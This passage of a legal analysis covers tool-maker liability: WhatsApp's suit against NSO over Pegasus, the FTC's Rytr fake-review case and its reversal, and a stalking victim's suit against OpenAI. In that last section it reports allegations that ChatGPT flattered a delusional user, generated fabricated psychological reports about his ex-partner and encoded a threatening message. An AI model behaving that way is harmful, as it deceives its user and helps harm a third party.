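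NSO developed several versions of the attack, which it called Heaven, Eden and Erised. When WhatsApp blocked one, NSO designed another. Citing a damages expert's testimony, The Record reports that customers paid up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to use these methods, and that NSO earned at least $31 million from them in 2019.

### Who operated Pegasus

The lawsuit made many of NSO's internal documents public, and Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) uses them to work out who did what. The customer chose the target, typed in a phone number and approved the installation. The system checked that the customer's licence covered the country, examined the phone and suggested a broad type of attack. The customer didn't necessarily learn which flaw the attack would use. The control panel and the servers that stored the stolen data were on the customer's premises.

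NSO did most of the rest. It found flaws in phones and apps and wrote the code to exploit them. An NSO team called White Services registered a separate set of accounts, web domains and servers for each customer, using false or anonymous details. NSO also ran the network that carried the attack to the phone and the stolen data back, and its staff monitored customers' systems around the clock for faults and security alerts. NSO had to keep replacing its attacks because phone makers' updates regularly broke them. Amnesty International concludes that Pegasus can't work without NSO's continuing involvement.

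NSO's executives described a similar division of work. Yaron Shohat, its chief operating officer at the time of the attack, testified that installation through WhatsApp was "a matter for NSO and the system to take care of". Ramon Eshkar, another executive, testified that NSO had obtained the WhatsApp accounts and controlled the servers. The Record took these quotations from court filings by WhatsApp, which naturally selected the testimony most damaging to NSO. NSO responded that only its customers operate the system and that its employees can't see the intelligence it gathers.

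The second half of that response may be true. According to a 2018 product description, NSO's support staff could see security alerts but not data about targets. A company can run most of an attack without knowing who the victim is or why the customer chose her. But the first half is hard to reconcile with the documents, because NSO ran much of the system that carried out the attack after the customer chose the target.

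### The immunity claim and the withheld code

NSO first argued that it shared its government customers' immunity because it had acted as their agent. An American statute, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, protects foreign governments from most lawsuits. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in November 2021, holding that a private company doesn't gain immunity by working for governments. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023.

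The parties then fought over evidence. In February 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ordered NSO to produce information showing everything the spyware did, and she later clarified that this included its source code. NSO produced code from only one server, and only Israeli citizens in Israel could look at it. It also failed to hand over internal emails. The judge said these failures might justify deciding the whole case against NSO, but she chose a milder penalty, treating it as established that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's servers in California.

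That finding strengthened the court's authority over an Israeli company, but there was also evidence that Pegasus code had passed through WhatsApp's California servers 43 times in May 2019. Lubin thinks the penalty makes the decision a weaker precedent, because the judge didn't have to fully decide when spyware merely passing through a state gives that state's courts power over the seller. A defendant that obeys discovery orders could still contest the point.

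### Why NSO was liable

On 20 December 2024 Judge Hamilton ruled that NSO was liable on all three remaining claims, leaving only the amount of damages for a jury.

The most important claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which also allows victims to sue. One way to break it is to use permitted access to a computer to obtain information one isn't entitled to. WhatsApp lets all its users send messages, so NSO was allowed to use its servers. NSO argued that it had taken information only from the targets' phones, which WhatsApp didn't own.

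Orin Kerr, a leading expert on the Act, had raised a similar objection to Apple's lawsuit against NSO. He thought that only the owners of hacked phones could sue, not a technology company with a commercial interest in them. Judge Hamilton avoided the question by relying on the fact that NSO had also obtained details of each phone's operating system and memory through WhatsApp's servers. She found that NSO had acted intentionally, because it had redesigned Pegasus to avoid detection after WhatsApp fixed the first flaw.

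NSO also argued that its customers, not NSO, had obtained the information. The judge replied in two brief remarks that the Act also covers people who conspire to break it, so she didn't need to decide whether NSO or its customers had operated Pegasus. She didn't describe the agreement behind the conspiracy, but NSO was selling governments licences for exactly this kind of access. A chatbot company has no comparable agreement with a subscriber who turns out to be a swindler.

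California's hacking law has much the same requirements, except that the unlawful access must take place in California. WhatsApp won its claim under that law for the same reasons.

The third claim, for breach of contract, shows most clearly how a toolmaker can be liable for its own conduct. WhatsApp's terms of service forbid users to reverse-engineer its software, or take it apart to learn how it works. NSO didn't dispute that it must have done this to build its modified version. It suggested that it might have done so before accepting the terms, but couldn't plausibly explain how it could have obtained the software without accepting them. The breach was complete before any customer entered a phone number, so it made no difference who operated Pegasus afterwards.

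None of these claims required WhatsApp to prove that governments had misused Pegasus. The judge kept the targets' identities and occupations from the jury, and later treated them as people "about whom nothing is known". The Act has an exception for lawful investigations by American agencies, but NSO hadn't made even an initial case that it applied to any of the targets. WhatsApp could have won even if every target had been a suspected terrorist, because NSO had no right to use WhatsApp's servers this way for anyone. The case is therefore a poor guide to liability for foreseeable misuse.

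### The damages and the injunction

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp the full $444,719 in compensation it sought. The jury also found that NSO had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $167,254,000 in punitive damages. The punitive award was about 376 times the compensation, and the U.S. Constitution forbids grossly excessive punitive awards.

On 17 October 2025 Judge Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to nine times the compensatory damages, or $4,002,471, according to MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025). A higher ratio would have required "particularly egregious" conduct. She wrote, in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*, that there had been too few cases of unlawful electronic surveillance in the smartphone era for her to conclude that NSO's conduct met that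 standard. The damages totalled $4,447,190, less than NSO's highest price for a one-year licence.

The injunction she granted the same day threatened NSO far more. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025) explains why she thought money alone wasn't enough. NSO still had the code and acknowledged that Pegasus still collected WhatsApp messages, though it said it no longer used WhatsApp's servers to install the program. When WhatsApp's lawyers asked NSO's head of research whether the company was still working to bypass WhatsApp's security, he answered, "this is our business". The judge also accepted that secretly reading users' messages harms WhatsApp itself, because privacy is part of what it offers them.

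The injunction bars NSO from developing or selling technology that interacts with WhatsApp, or creating WhatsApp accounts, without WhatsApp's written permission. NSO must also destroy its code that depends on WhatsApp. Opening an account is normally lawful, but the judge banned it because NSO had used accounts to prepare its attacks. She refused to extend the order to Meta's other products and excluded NSO's foreign government customers, who weren't parties to the case. Excluding the customers matters less than it might for an ordinary product, because they depend on NSO to keep Pegasus working.

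NSO appealed in November 2025 and asked the judge to suspend the injunction in the meantime. It argued that it could never recover deleted code and that the order would stop American agencies from buying Pegasus, according to CyberScoop's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*. Smalley reports in *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp* that the judge refused in December but gave NSO up to 45 days to seek relief from the appeals court.

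The appeal, No. 25-7380 in the Ninth Circuit, challenges the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). NSO was still filing written arguments in August 2026, when it asked the court to cancel an award of WhatsApp's legal fees if the court reversed any other part of the judgment, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

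### The failed contempt motion

In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction. WhatsApp said it had found 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links connected with NSO. Its only evidence was a written statement by Andrew Blaich, a Meta investigator, who said the accounts had "technical and behavioral signatures" that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp kept the details secret so that spyware companies couldn't learn how it detects them.

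On 16 October 2026, the judge refused to hold NSO in contempt. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) stresses that she found only that WhatsApp hadn't proved a violation of the injunction by "clear and convincing evidence", not that NSO had obeyed it. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken a "calculated risk" by giving so little detail, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, warned that requiring companies to disclose such detail would let the spyware industry escape all accountability. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in September 2024, partly because it feared having to reveal how it protects its users.

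A dating site would face a similar choice if it accused an AI company of running fake profiles. To prove that the company's software ran them, the site might have to reveal how it recognises fakes, which would help both the company and scammers avoid detection.

### The journalists who could not sue

People whose phones were infected have had much less success in American courts. Carlos Dada and his colleagues at El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, sued NSO in California in November 2022. Someone had infected their phones with Pegasus at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, often shortly before they published major investigations. They asked the court to order NSO to delete the stolen information and name the customer responsible.

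In March 2024 a judge dismissed *Dada v. NSO Group* as "entirely foreign" under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court turn away a case that belongs in another country's courts. The journalists appealed. EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* reports that the appeal judges seemed sympathetic to the journalists' argument that the use of American infrastructure gave California an interest in the case. The appeals court set aside the dismissal and sent the case back to the lower court.

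The trial court dismissed the journalists' case again on 30 September 2026. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they failed this time to show that the Californian court had jurisdiction. Their lawyers plan to appeal again, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. A dismissal on either ground doesn't decide whether NSO wronged the journalists.

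Other victims lost on similar grounds. In October 2023 a judge in Virginia dismissed a claim by the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, because she was an Egyptian citizen and hadn't adequately alleged that she was in Virginia during the attacks. In September 2024 a judge in California dismissed a claim by Corallo, a Dutch citizen who was living in the Caribbean during the attacks. Judge Hamilton distinguished these cases from WhatsApp's mainly because WhatsApp and Meta were American companies based in her district.

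WhatsApp therefore won compensation for an attack on its servers, while foreign journalists who had lost their private messages couldn't get a hearing. Kerr's reading of the hacking law would make things worse for foreign victims, because only the phones' owners could sue, and many of them can't get their claims heard in an American court. The woman who lost her savings to an invented engineer wouldn't normally have this problem if she and the companies behind the app were all in the United States, but she might if the app's developer was abroad and had few connections with her state.

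### Hosted models and open weights

Pegasus was part product and part service, so it is useful for comparing two ways of offering an AI model. A hosted model produces each answer on servers its developer owns or rents, while a downloaded open-weights model can run without the developer.

| | Pegasus | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weights model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the victim | The customer | The user | The user |
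| Whose computers do the work | Partly NSO's, partly the customer's | The developer's | The user's or a hosting company's |
| What the maker can see | Security alerts but no target data, according to NSO | Usually the conversation and the account | Normally nothing |
| Can the maker stop a particular user? | Yes, by withdrawing its servers and support | Yes, by closing the account | No |

The developer of a hosted model controls even more of the process than NSO did, because the whole model runs on the developer's computers. If those computers generated the message that deceived a victim, the developer would struggle to argue that the customer alone operated the software. If another company alters an open-weights model and offers it as a service, that company becomes the operator, though the law may still divide responsibility for the alterations.

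The difference also affects what a court can order. A court can order the developer of a hosted model to withdraw it or block a particular use, and the change applies to every user. Once people have downloaded open weights, an order to delete the developer's copy would leave theirs intact. NSO's customers had some equipment of their own, but they couldn't keep Pegasus working for long without the company.

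The comparison fails because the makers' conduct differs. NSO used WhatsApp's servers to obtain information it had no right to, and broke its contract with WhatsApp. A chatbot that writes a lie for a user doesn't break into anything. Hosting the model makes it harder for the company to claim it did nothing, but the woman would still have to prove that what it did was unlawful.

NSO's purpose was also much easier to prove than a chatbot developer's would be. NSO designed its software to get past WhatsApp's security and redesigned it when WhatsApp blocked it. A chatbot developer's control over its servers doesn't show that the developer wants anyone to commit fraud.

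A persona app could come closer to Pegasus if the company registered profiles on the dating site for its customers, logged in to them and sent the messages from its own servers. If the site's terms forbade fake or automated profiles, the site could sue the company for breach of contract without proving that any particular reader was deceived. It might also have a claim under the hacking law if the company used those profiles to collect information that the site kept from ordinary members. If the site blocked the profiles and the company rewrote its software to get around the block, a court could treat the rewrite as evidence of intent, as Judge Hamilton did with NSO's redesigns.

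In the original example the man copies the messages by hand, so the app never connects to the dating site, and the site's contract claim would normally be against him. If the site won, it would recover only its own losses, such as the cost of finding and removing the profiles. The woman would need a separate claim to recover her savings.

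## Rytr: an AI writing tool accused of enabling deception

NSO lost because of what it did to WhatsApp's servers, so the court never had to decide how far a developer is liable for what its customers do. The American case closest to that question involved Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing tool. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people with fake reviews, and Rytr accepted a 20-year ban on selling review-writing services. In December 2025, after a change of commissioners, the FTC cancelled the ban because it no longer thought Rytr had broken the law.

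### Reviews from a few words of input

Rytr sold a writing service through its website. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the service had 43 "use cases", including emails, blogs, story plots and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". Subscribers paid $9 a month for 100,000 characters or $29 for unlimited text, and both plans included all 43 use cases. Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023.

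To get a review, the user chose a language and a tone, such as "convincing" or "worried", and typed a few words. When one user entered "this product" as the name and "dog shampoo" as the title, the software wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked about "this roofing company near me" and got a review in the voice of a professional roofer who had used the company for over two years. Neither user had typed anything to support these details. The FTC concluded that such reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who copied and published them.

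The FTC counted 24 Rytr subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 with more than 1,000 and 630 with more than 100. In December 2022 one subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches, or about 1,260 a day. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. A third signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews of a business with the same name.

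### The charges and the ban

The FTC brought two charges against Rytr under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The first charge was that Rytr had supplied a tool for deception, which can itself be a deceptive practice under the theory of means and instrumentalities. The second was that offering the feature was unfair to consumers. To support both charges, the FTC alleged that the feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use", meaning little or none.

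*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces the means and instrumentalities theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case. Winsted Hosiery had sold retailers clothing falsely labeled as wool. The retailers knew the truth, so the company argued that it had deceived nobody. But the Court held it responsible because it had given the retailers the means to deceive their customers.

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 barred it from selling or promoting any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials, but imposed no fine. Holyoak (2024) notes in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that Rytr had already withdrawn the review feature by September, so the company had little reason to pay for a court battle. The ban did not cover Rytr's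 general writing tools, so a subscriber could presumably still use them to generate a review, as long as Rytr didn't promote them for that purpose.

Consumer groups wanted the FTC to go further and make Rytr restrict requests clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. Another group wanted Rytr to keep records of its training data. The FTC (2024) rejected both ideas in its replies to these comments.

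### Fake-review machine or drafting aid

The three commissioners who voted for the case, led by the chair, Lina Khan, had a reasonable argument that Rytr's feature differed from an ordinary writing tool. It could invent a customer's experience of a product instead of polishing the customer's own account, and subscribers could use it without limit. Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer organisation that supported the case, stressed the same combination of limited input and unlimited output. Nobody could honestly review 39,200 handbags and watches, so the usage figures made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

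SIIA, a software industry trade association, objected in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) that the FTC was extending liability to makers of multi-use tools not designed or intended for deception. The FTC replied that it had focused narrowly on the facts of this case and had not concluded that every company offering a review generator was breaking the law.

Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, thought the theory had no such limit. He argued that someone could use almost anything to write a false advertisement, so the FTC could equally condemn the makers of "pencils, paper, printers, computers, smartphones, word processors" and billboards. He also cited *Sony*, which protects products with substantial lawful uses.

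The pencil comparison is a good argument against basing liability on possible misuse alone. It is weaker against the FTC's actual allegations, because pencils and ordinary word processors don't supply the words or invent details such as two years of dealings with a roofing company.

Ferguson's argument about evidence is stronger. He accepted that the FTC can act against a product with no reasonable use except deception, and wrote that he might have supported the case if the allegation had been true. But he saw an obvious honest use. A customer who finds reviews hard to write can generate a draft, remove whatever is wrong and post the rest.

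The two sides therefore agreed on much of the law and disagreed mainly about how people used the feature, and neither had good evidence on that. The FTC counted the heaviest users but never gave the total number of users, so nobody could tell whether the heaviest were typical. Holyoak noted that the FTC also didn't report how many subscribers with unlimited access had generated only a few reviews.

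Ferguson also raised a constitutional objection. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the tools people use to speak, and he thought the FTC's theory would let it ban Microsoft Word because someone had written a fake review with it. This objection also depends on the disputed extent of honest use. It is persuasive if the feature helped many people express their own opinions, but much less so if nearly all its customers were making opinions up.

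### Three ways to supply the means of deception

On 22 December 2025 Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, and Mark Meador voted 2–0 to set the ban aside. None of the three commissioners who had approved it was still in office. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Meador accepted that means and instrumentalities is a valid theory and described at least three situations in which it may apply, but found that none matched the allegations against Rytr.

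A company can be liable if it gives sellers misleading marketing material that they then use on consumers. In *Regina*, a 1963 appeal decision, a supplier gave retailers a deceptive list price, which they repeated to shoppers. Ferguson and Meador thought Rytr was different because the FTC had alleged only that customers might have used Rytr's tool to create deceptive material, not that Rytr had created any itself.

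This is the least convincing part of their reasoning, because Rytr's software did write the sentences about the shiny coat and the roofer. Holyoak had argued more convincingly in 2024 that any misrepresentation was the users', because they chose the tone and decided whether to correct or post a draft. Regina's list price was already misleading when it left the supplier, whereas a glowing review of dog shampoo becomes false only when someone without that experience publishes it as their own.

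Whose statement it is matters because the FTC has applied a low standard for liability to companies that originate misleading statements. In *Shell Oil* (1999), it wrote that the originator is liable if it passes the statement on with reason to expect that consumers "may possibly be deceived". If a chatbot company counts as the originator of the text its software generates, the FTC might not need to show that the company knew anything about a particular customer. Ferguson and Meador didn't discuss this possibility.

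The classic examples of supplying an inherently deceptive product involve punch boards and push cards, which manufacturers custom-made for shops to use in illegal lotteries. Ferguson and Meador reasoned that a product with a legitimate use can't be inherently deceptive, and that the FTC's own complaint had acknowledged such a use, producing an editable first draft. But the paragraph they cite describes only how quickly and easily the service generated detailed, genuine-sounding reviews, and doesn't mention drafts or editing. Honest use is easy to imagine, but the earlier commissioners had not conceded it.

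Ferguson and Meador also referred to the legitimate uses of Rytr's "platform", although the charges concerned one feature. Whether a court considers the whole service or the single feature could decide other cases. If it counts every function of the service, a company can protect a deceptive feature by selling it together with 42 harmless ones. If it looks at each feature separately, the developer of a general chatbot still faces little risk, but a developer would have to justify a button that produces fake hospital bills by that button's own honest uses.

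A supplier of a dual-use product can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive. Ferguson's example is *Waltham Watch* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to another company, which used the name to make people believe that the clockmaker had made the company's clocks. The court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing to stop it.

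Ferguson and Meador accepted that the usage figures came closest to meeting this requirement. But the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that subscribers were using the reviews to deceive people, or even that anyone had published them.

The figures deserved more attention than this, because "reason to know" is a lower standard than knowledge. The subscriber who wrote thousands of reviews of what seems to have been their own business is especially hard to explain, since a business can't honestly write customer reviews of itself. Holyoak admitted in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them. But the FTC did not allege that anyone at Rytr had looked at the figures. The order leaves open whether a company has reason to know what it could find by searching its own records. The answer would matter a great deal to chatbot companies,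 which can store far more conversations than their staff could read.

### The unfairness charge

The unfairness test, the same one as in the stalkerware cases, required the FTC to show actual or likely harm but not intent. Unlike a hidden phone monitor, which invades someone's privacy as soon as it starts working, a draft review harms nobody until someone publishes it.

The 2024 majority argued that fake reviews cause people to waste money on poor products and honest businesses to lose sales, and that readers can't tell a generated review from a real one. Ferguson and Meador replied that the FTC had not shown that Rytr's feature caused this harm or was likely to. They also thought the majority had ignored the benefits of a tool that saves people time.

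Holyoak had illustrated those benefits with a hypothetical dog owner who might not think to mention shedding until she reads in the draft that the shampoo reduced it. She then remembers that her dog has been shedding more, corrects the draft and posts a more useful review. Honest businesses would also gain if the tool encouraged more of their real customers to write reviews.

The example shows that honest use is possible, but not that it was common. Section 5 also covers practices that are only likely to cause injury, so the FTC did not necessarily need a published fake review to make its case. People seldom generate 83,000 reviews without planning to post any. Still, the FTC had samples of the text and could have looked for matching reviews online. Ferguson, who had to vote on the case, wrote that he knew of no published example. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for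 burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will now want evidence of consumer harm before it brings an unfairness charge.

### The White House plan behind the reversal

The reversal also had a political basis. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr decision as the first FTC action to carry out the plan. Rytr had not petitioned for the decision but agreed to it. According to lawyers quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify the order rather than cancel it.

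In the order, Ferguson and Meador based the policy argument on the legal one. They reasoned that because Rytr had broken no law, the ban protected nobody and so unduly burdened innovation. Ferguson and Holyoak had set out the legal argument in September 2024, ten months before the plan existed, so they did not invent it to carry out the plan. But without the plan, the FTC might well not have reopened the settled case.

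No court ruled on either interpretation of the law. Khan's majority never had to defend its theory before a judge because Rytr settled, and nobody opposed the reversal because Rytr consented to it. Holyoak had warned in 2024 against using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject, because other companies read them and change their behaviour. The same caution applies to the 2025 order. A company accused of supplying a tool for deception would certainly cite it, but a judge could disagree with it and future commissioners could abandon it.

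The FTC still pursues some AI cases. On the day he dissented in Rytr's case, Ferguson supported one against DoNotPay, which was accused of deceiving consumers about what its own AI service could do. According to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), the FTC is shifting its attention from the tools that write fake reviews to the businesses that publish them.

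### What evidence would have been enough?

The knowledge test is the FTC's most realistic way to pursue a dual-use writing tool, and the 2025 order leaves it available. The case against Rytr lacked evidence that particular subscribers had published fakes and that Rytr had some awareness of what they were doing. The following examples are hypothetical.

| Evidence | What it would help prove | What it would leave open |
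| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews on a shopping site that match text in Rytr's records | A subscriber published the reviews | Whether they were false and whether Rytr knew |
| A complaint from the site, with links to fake reviews and the subscriber's name | Rytr had reason to know what this subscriber was doing | Whether it knew about anyone else |
| A subscriber's email asking how to stop the site from detecting fakes | The subscriber planned to deceive people | Whether an employee read it |
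| An internal report on the heaviest users and the businesses they reviewed | Someone at Rytr had noticed the pattern | Whether anyone published the reviews |

The complaint from the shopping site would probably be the most useful, provided that Rytr then kept serving the subscriber. The order matters because the test is what the supplier knew about how the customer *will* use the product. A company that promptly closes the account after learning about a fake review has a good defence for what it supplied earlier, but one that confirms the complaint and renews the subscription looks much more like the clockmaker in *Waltham Watch*.

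A general warning that people use AI to write fake reviews would add little to the FTC's case, because every AI company already knows this. Treating that knowledge as reason to know what each customer is doing would bring back the broad theory that Ferguson attacked. But the FTC would not have to show that Rytr wanted the deception to succeed, which a claimant normally must show under *Grokster*. In this respect the test is easier to meet than inducement or aiding and abetting.

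It might not stay that way. Ferguson accepted "reason to know" in one part of his dissent, but wrote near the end that the government must show the defendant "knew that he was participating" in someone else's deception. The 2025 order uses the lower standard, "reason to know." Ferguson also showed that the FTC has described the means and instrumentalities theory inconsistently, sometimes as direct liability and sometimes as a way of reaching people who help others. A defendant could use this inconsistency to argue that the theory is a form of aiding and abetting, which section 5 doesn't mention and Congress therefore never included.

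The woman who lost her savings to an invented engineer could not sue under section 5 herself, because only the FTC can enforce it. Many states have similar consumer protection laws that allow private claims, and their courts often look to FTC decisions for guidance. Unlike the FTC in Rytr's case, she could show the messages that deceived her and the money she lost, but she would still have to show what the company knew about the man who sent them.

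### The proposed rule on tools for impersonation

While it pursued Rytr, the FTC was trying to write the theory into a rule, which would have let it seek civil penalties from companies that broke it. In October 2022 it proposed to ban impersonating businesses and government bodies, and to ban supplying the means and instrumentalities for doing so. The Federal Register's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) reports that 22 comments addressed the second ban. Most of these commenters supported it, but many wanted changes, and some feared that it would make suppliers strictly liable for scams they knew nothing about.

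In March 2024 the FTC published its final ban on impersonation without the part about suppliers. On the same day it proposed a narrower version of that part, covering anyone who provides goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that someone will use them for unlawful impersonation. It also proposed to ban the impersonation of individuals. Supporters of that change, including AARP, an organisation for older Americans, pointed to romance scams. AARP had received reports of more than $500 million in losses from such scams in 2021.

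Together, these proposals would have come fairly close to the British offence of supplying articles for use in fraud. They covered only impersonation and carried no prison sentence, but "reason to know" is easier to prove than the knowledge or intention the Fraud Act requires.

The FTC maintained that the rule on suppliers would not change what was legal, because section 5 already banned the same conduct. Technology companies and their investors disagreed. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), trade associations feared that the rule would require companies to police misuse and would discourage them from developing useful products. TechFreedom, a think tank, questioned whether it could apply to AI tools that Section 230 protects. In the same notice, published on 26 December 2024, the FTC announced that it would not proceed with the rule "at this time". It gave no detailed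 reason, and had finalised the ban on Rytr under the same theory ten days earlier.

The FTC kept the proposal on impersonating individuals and scheduled a hearing on it for January 2025. In September 2026 the FTC (2026) again considered the role of companies that help impersonators, asking for comments on online platforms. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes its concern that platforms profit from optimising advertisements "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". The FTC treats this indifference as part of the problem, although Twitter's similar practice of treating all users alike had helped to protect it in *Taamneh*.

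The announcement was only a request for comments and did not include the text of a new rule. It also concerned how platforms direct advertisements to people, so any rule that follows may not apply to a company whose software only writes the scam.

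## Chatbots sued as defective products: the stalking case against OpenAI

A private victim can't enforce the FTC Act, and aiding and abetting requires proof of what a company knew and whether it meant to help. Many people who say a chatbot harmed them have therefore relied on product liability and negligence, which concern how safe the software was and how carefully the company ran it. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) cites a tracker of nearly 100 American liability cases against AI developers. In many of these cases, the injured person was the chatbot's user. But Jane Doe, as the court papers call her, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 9 April 2026, alleging that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and humiliate her.

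### What Doe alleges

This account comes from Doe's side, and no court has decided whether it is true. Doe had no access to the man's chat logs when she sued, so her complaint relies on what he sent her, including emails to OpenAI on which he secretly copied her.

The man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, used OpenAI's GPT-4o model in ChatGPT for months and came to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. The chatbot allegedly praised the discovery, agreed that powerful people were watching him and, by his own account, rated him a "level 10 in sanity". After Doe ended the relationship, he used ChatGPT to write dozens of psychological reports about her. One gave him 96% for integrity and her 26%. Another rated her on twelve behavioural dimensions, and several referred to a clinical citation style that doesn't exist. He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues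 and clients.

On 28 August 2025 OpenAI closed the user's account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons", and it rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it reopened the account and apologised for closing it by mistake. Doe alleges that a human reviewer decided to reopen it. Within days the user emailed OpenAI's safety team about his missing premium subscription and included a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name. The team replied with advice on logging in.

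On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She identified him as her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day, calling her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she alleges that she heard nothing more and that he kept his access. Over the following weeks he left her threatening voicemails. He also had ChatGPT convert a message hinting at her death into Base64, a common computer encoding, and sent it to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility.

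Doe's allegation that the reviewer restored an account containing conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" is weaker than it first appears. She knows those titles from a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks later, so the conversations may not have existed at the time of the review. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), also thinks the second title probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates their babies, not to a plan for violence.

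### The restraining order of 13 April

Four days after Doe sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on 8 April. Doe's lawyers had asked for more in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). They wanted OpenAI to tell her if he tried to return, and to warn the police and anyone else he appeared to threaten.

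The order doesn't mean that OpenAI is liable. A California judge deciding whether to grant temporary relief weighs the claimant's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and strength on one can make up for weakness on the other. Suspending one account would do OpenAI very little harm, while Doe feared for her life.

OpenAI objected that the order might violate the man's First Amendment rights. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Volokh considers the concern serious. OpenAI can close an account whenever it likes, but a court order is government action, and the man wasn't a party to the case and couldn't defend himself. Volokh's research assistant, who followed the hearing, reported that the judge didn't discuss the point.

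The April order appears to be the latest ruling the press has reported in the case, and it is unclear whether the court replaced it with a longer injunction in May. The order for the chat logs may prove more important than the suspension. The Alassaf family and Mexico lost their cases before they could see any internal records, but Doe was due to get the conversations eight days after she sued.

### Claims that don't require a wrongful purpose

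None of Doe's claims requires her to prove that OpenAI wanted anyone to harass her. She doesn't accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting her stalker. OpenAI could answer such a claim by citing *Taamneh* and arguing that it merely failed to remove a dangerous user, as Twitter failed to remove ISIS.

| Claim | What Doe must show about OpenAI | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design defect | It supplied software with an unsafe design | Whether a chatbot is a product |
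| Failure to warn | It gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about | Whether a warning would have changed anything |
| Negligence | It was careless in designing ChatGPT or handling the account | Whether it owed her a duty of care |
| Negligent entrustment | It gave access to someone it should have known was likely to use it dangerously | Whether the rule covers an online account |
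| Unfair competition | Its business practices were unlawful, unfair or misleading | The statute doesn't provide for damages |

The design claim rests on strict liability, so even a careful company can lose. Doe brings the warning claim under both strict liability and negligence. Negligent entrustment usually concerns physical objects, and the standard example is lending a car to a drunk person. The comparison with an online account has merit because OpenAI could revoke access at any moment, while a car's owner can't easily take the car back once the driver has left.

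The failure-to-warn claims look weakest. An on-screen notice that ChatGPT may flatter its users would probably not have persuaded a man who trusted it more than anyone he knew. Doe also argues that OpenAI should have warned her personally, but that depends on whether the company had a duty to protect her.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability began with physical goods. In 1963 the California Supreme Court applied it to a power tool that had injured a man in his home workshop. The maker could prevent such accidents more easily than the buyer, and could spread their cost over all its sales. In 1969 the same court extended the rule to bystanders in a case about a defective car. Doe's claim therefore doesn't fail just because someone else was using ChatGPT.

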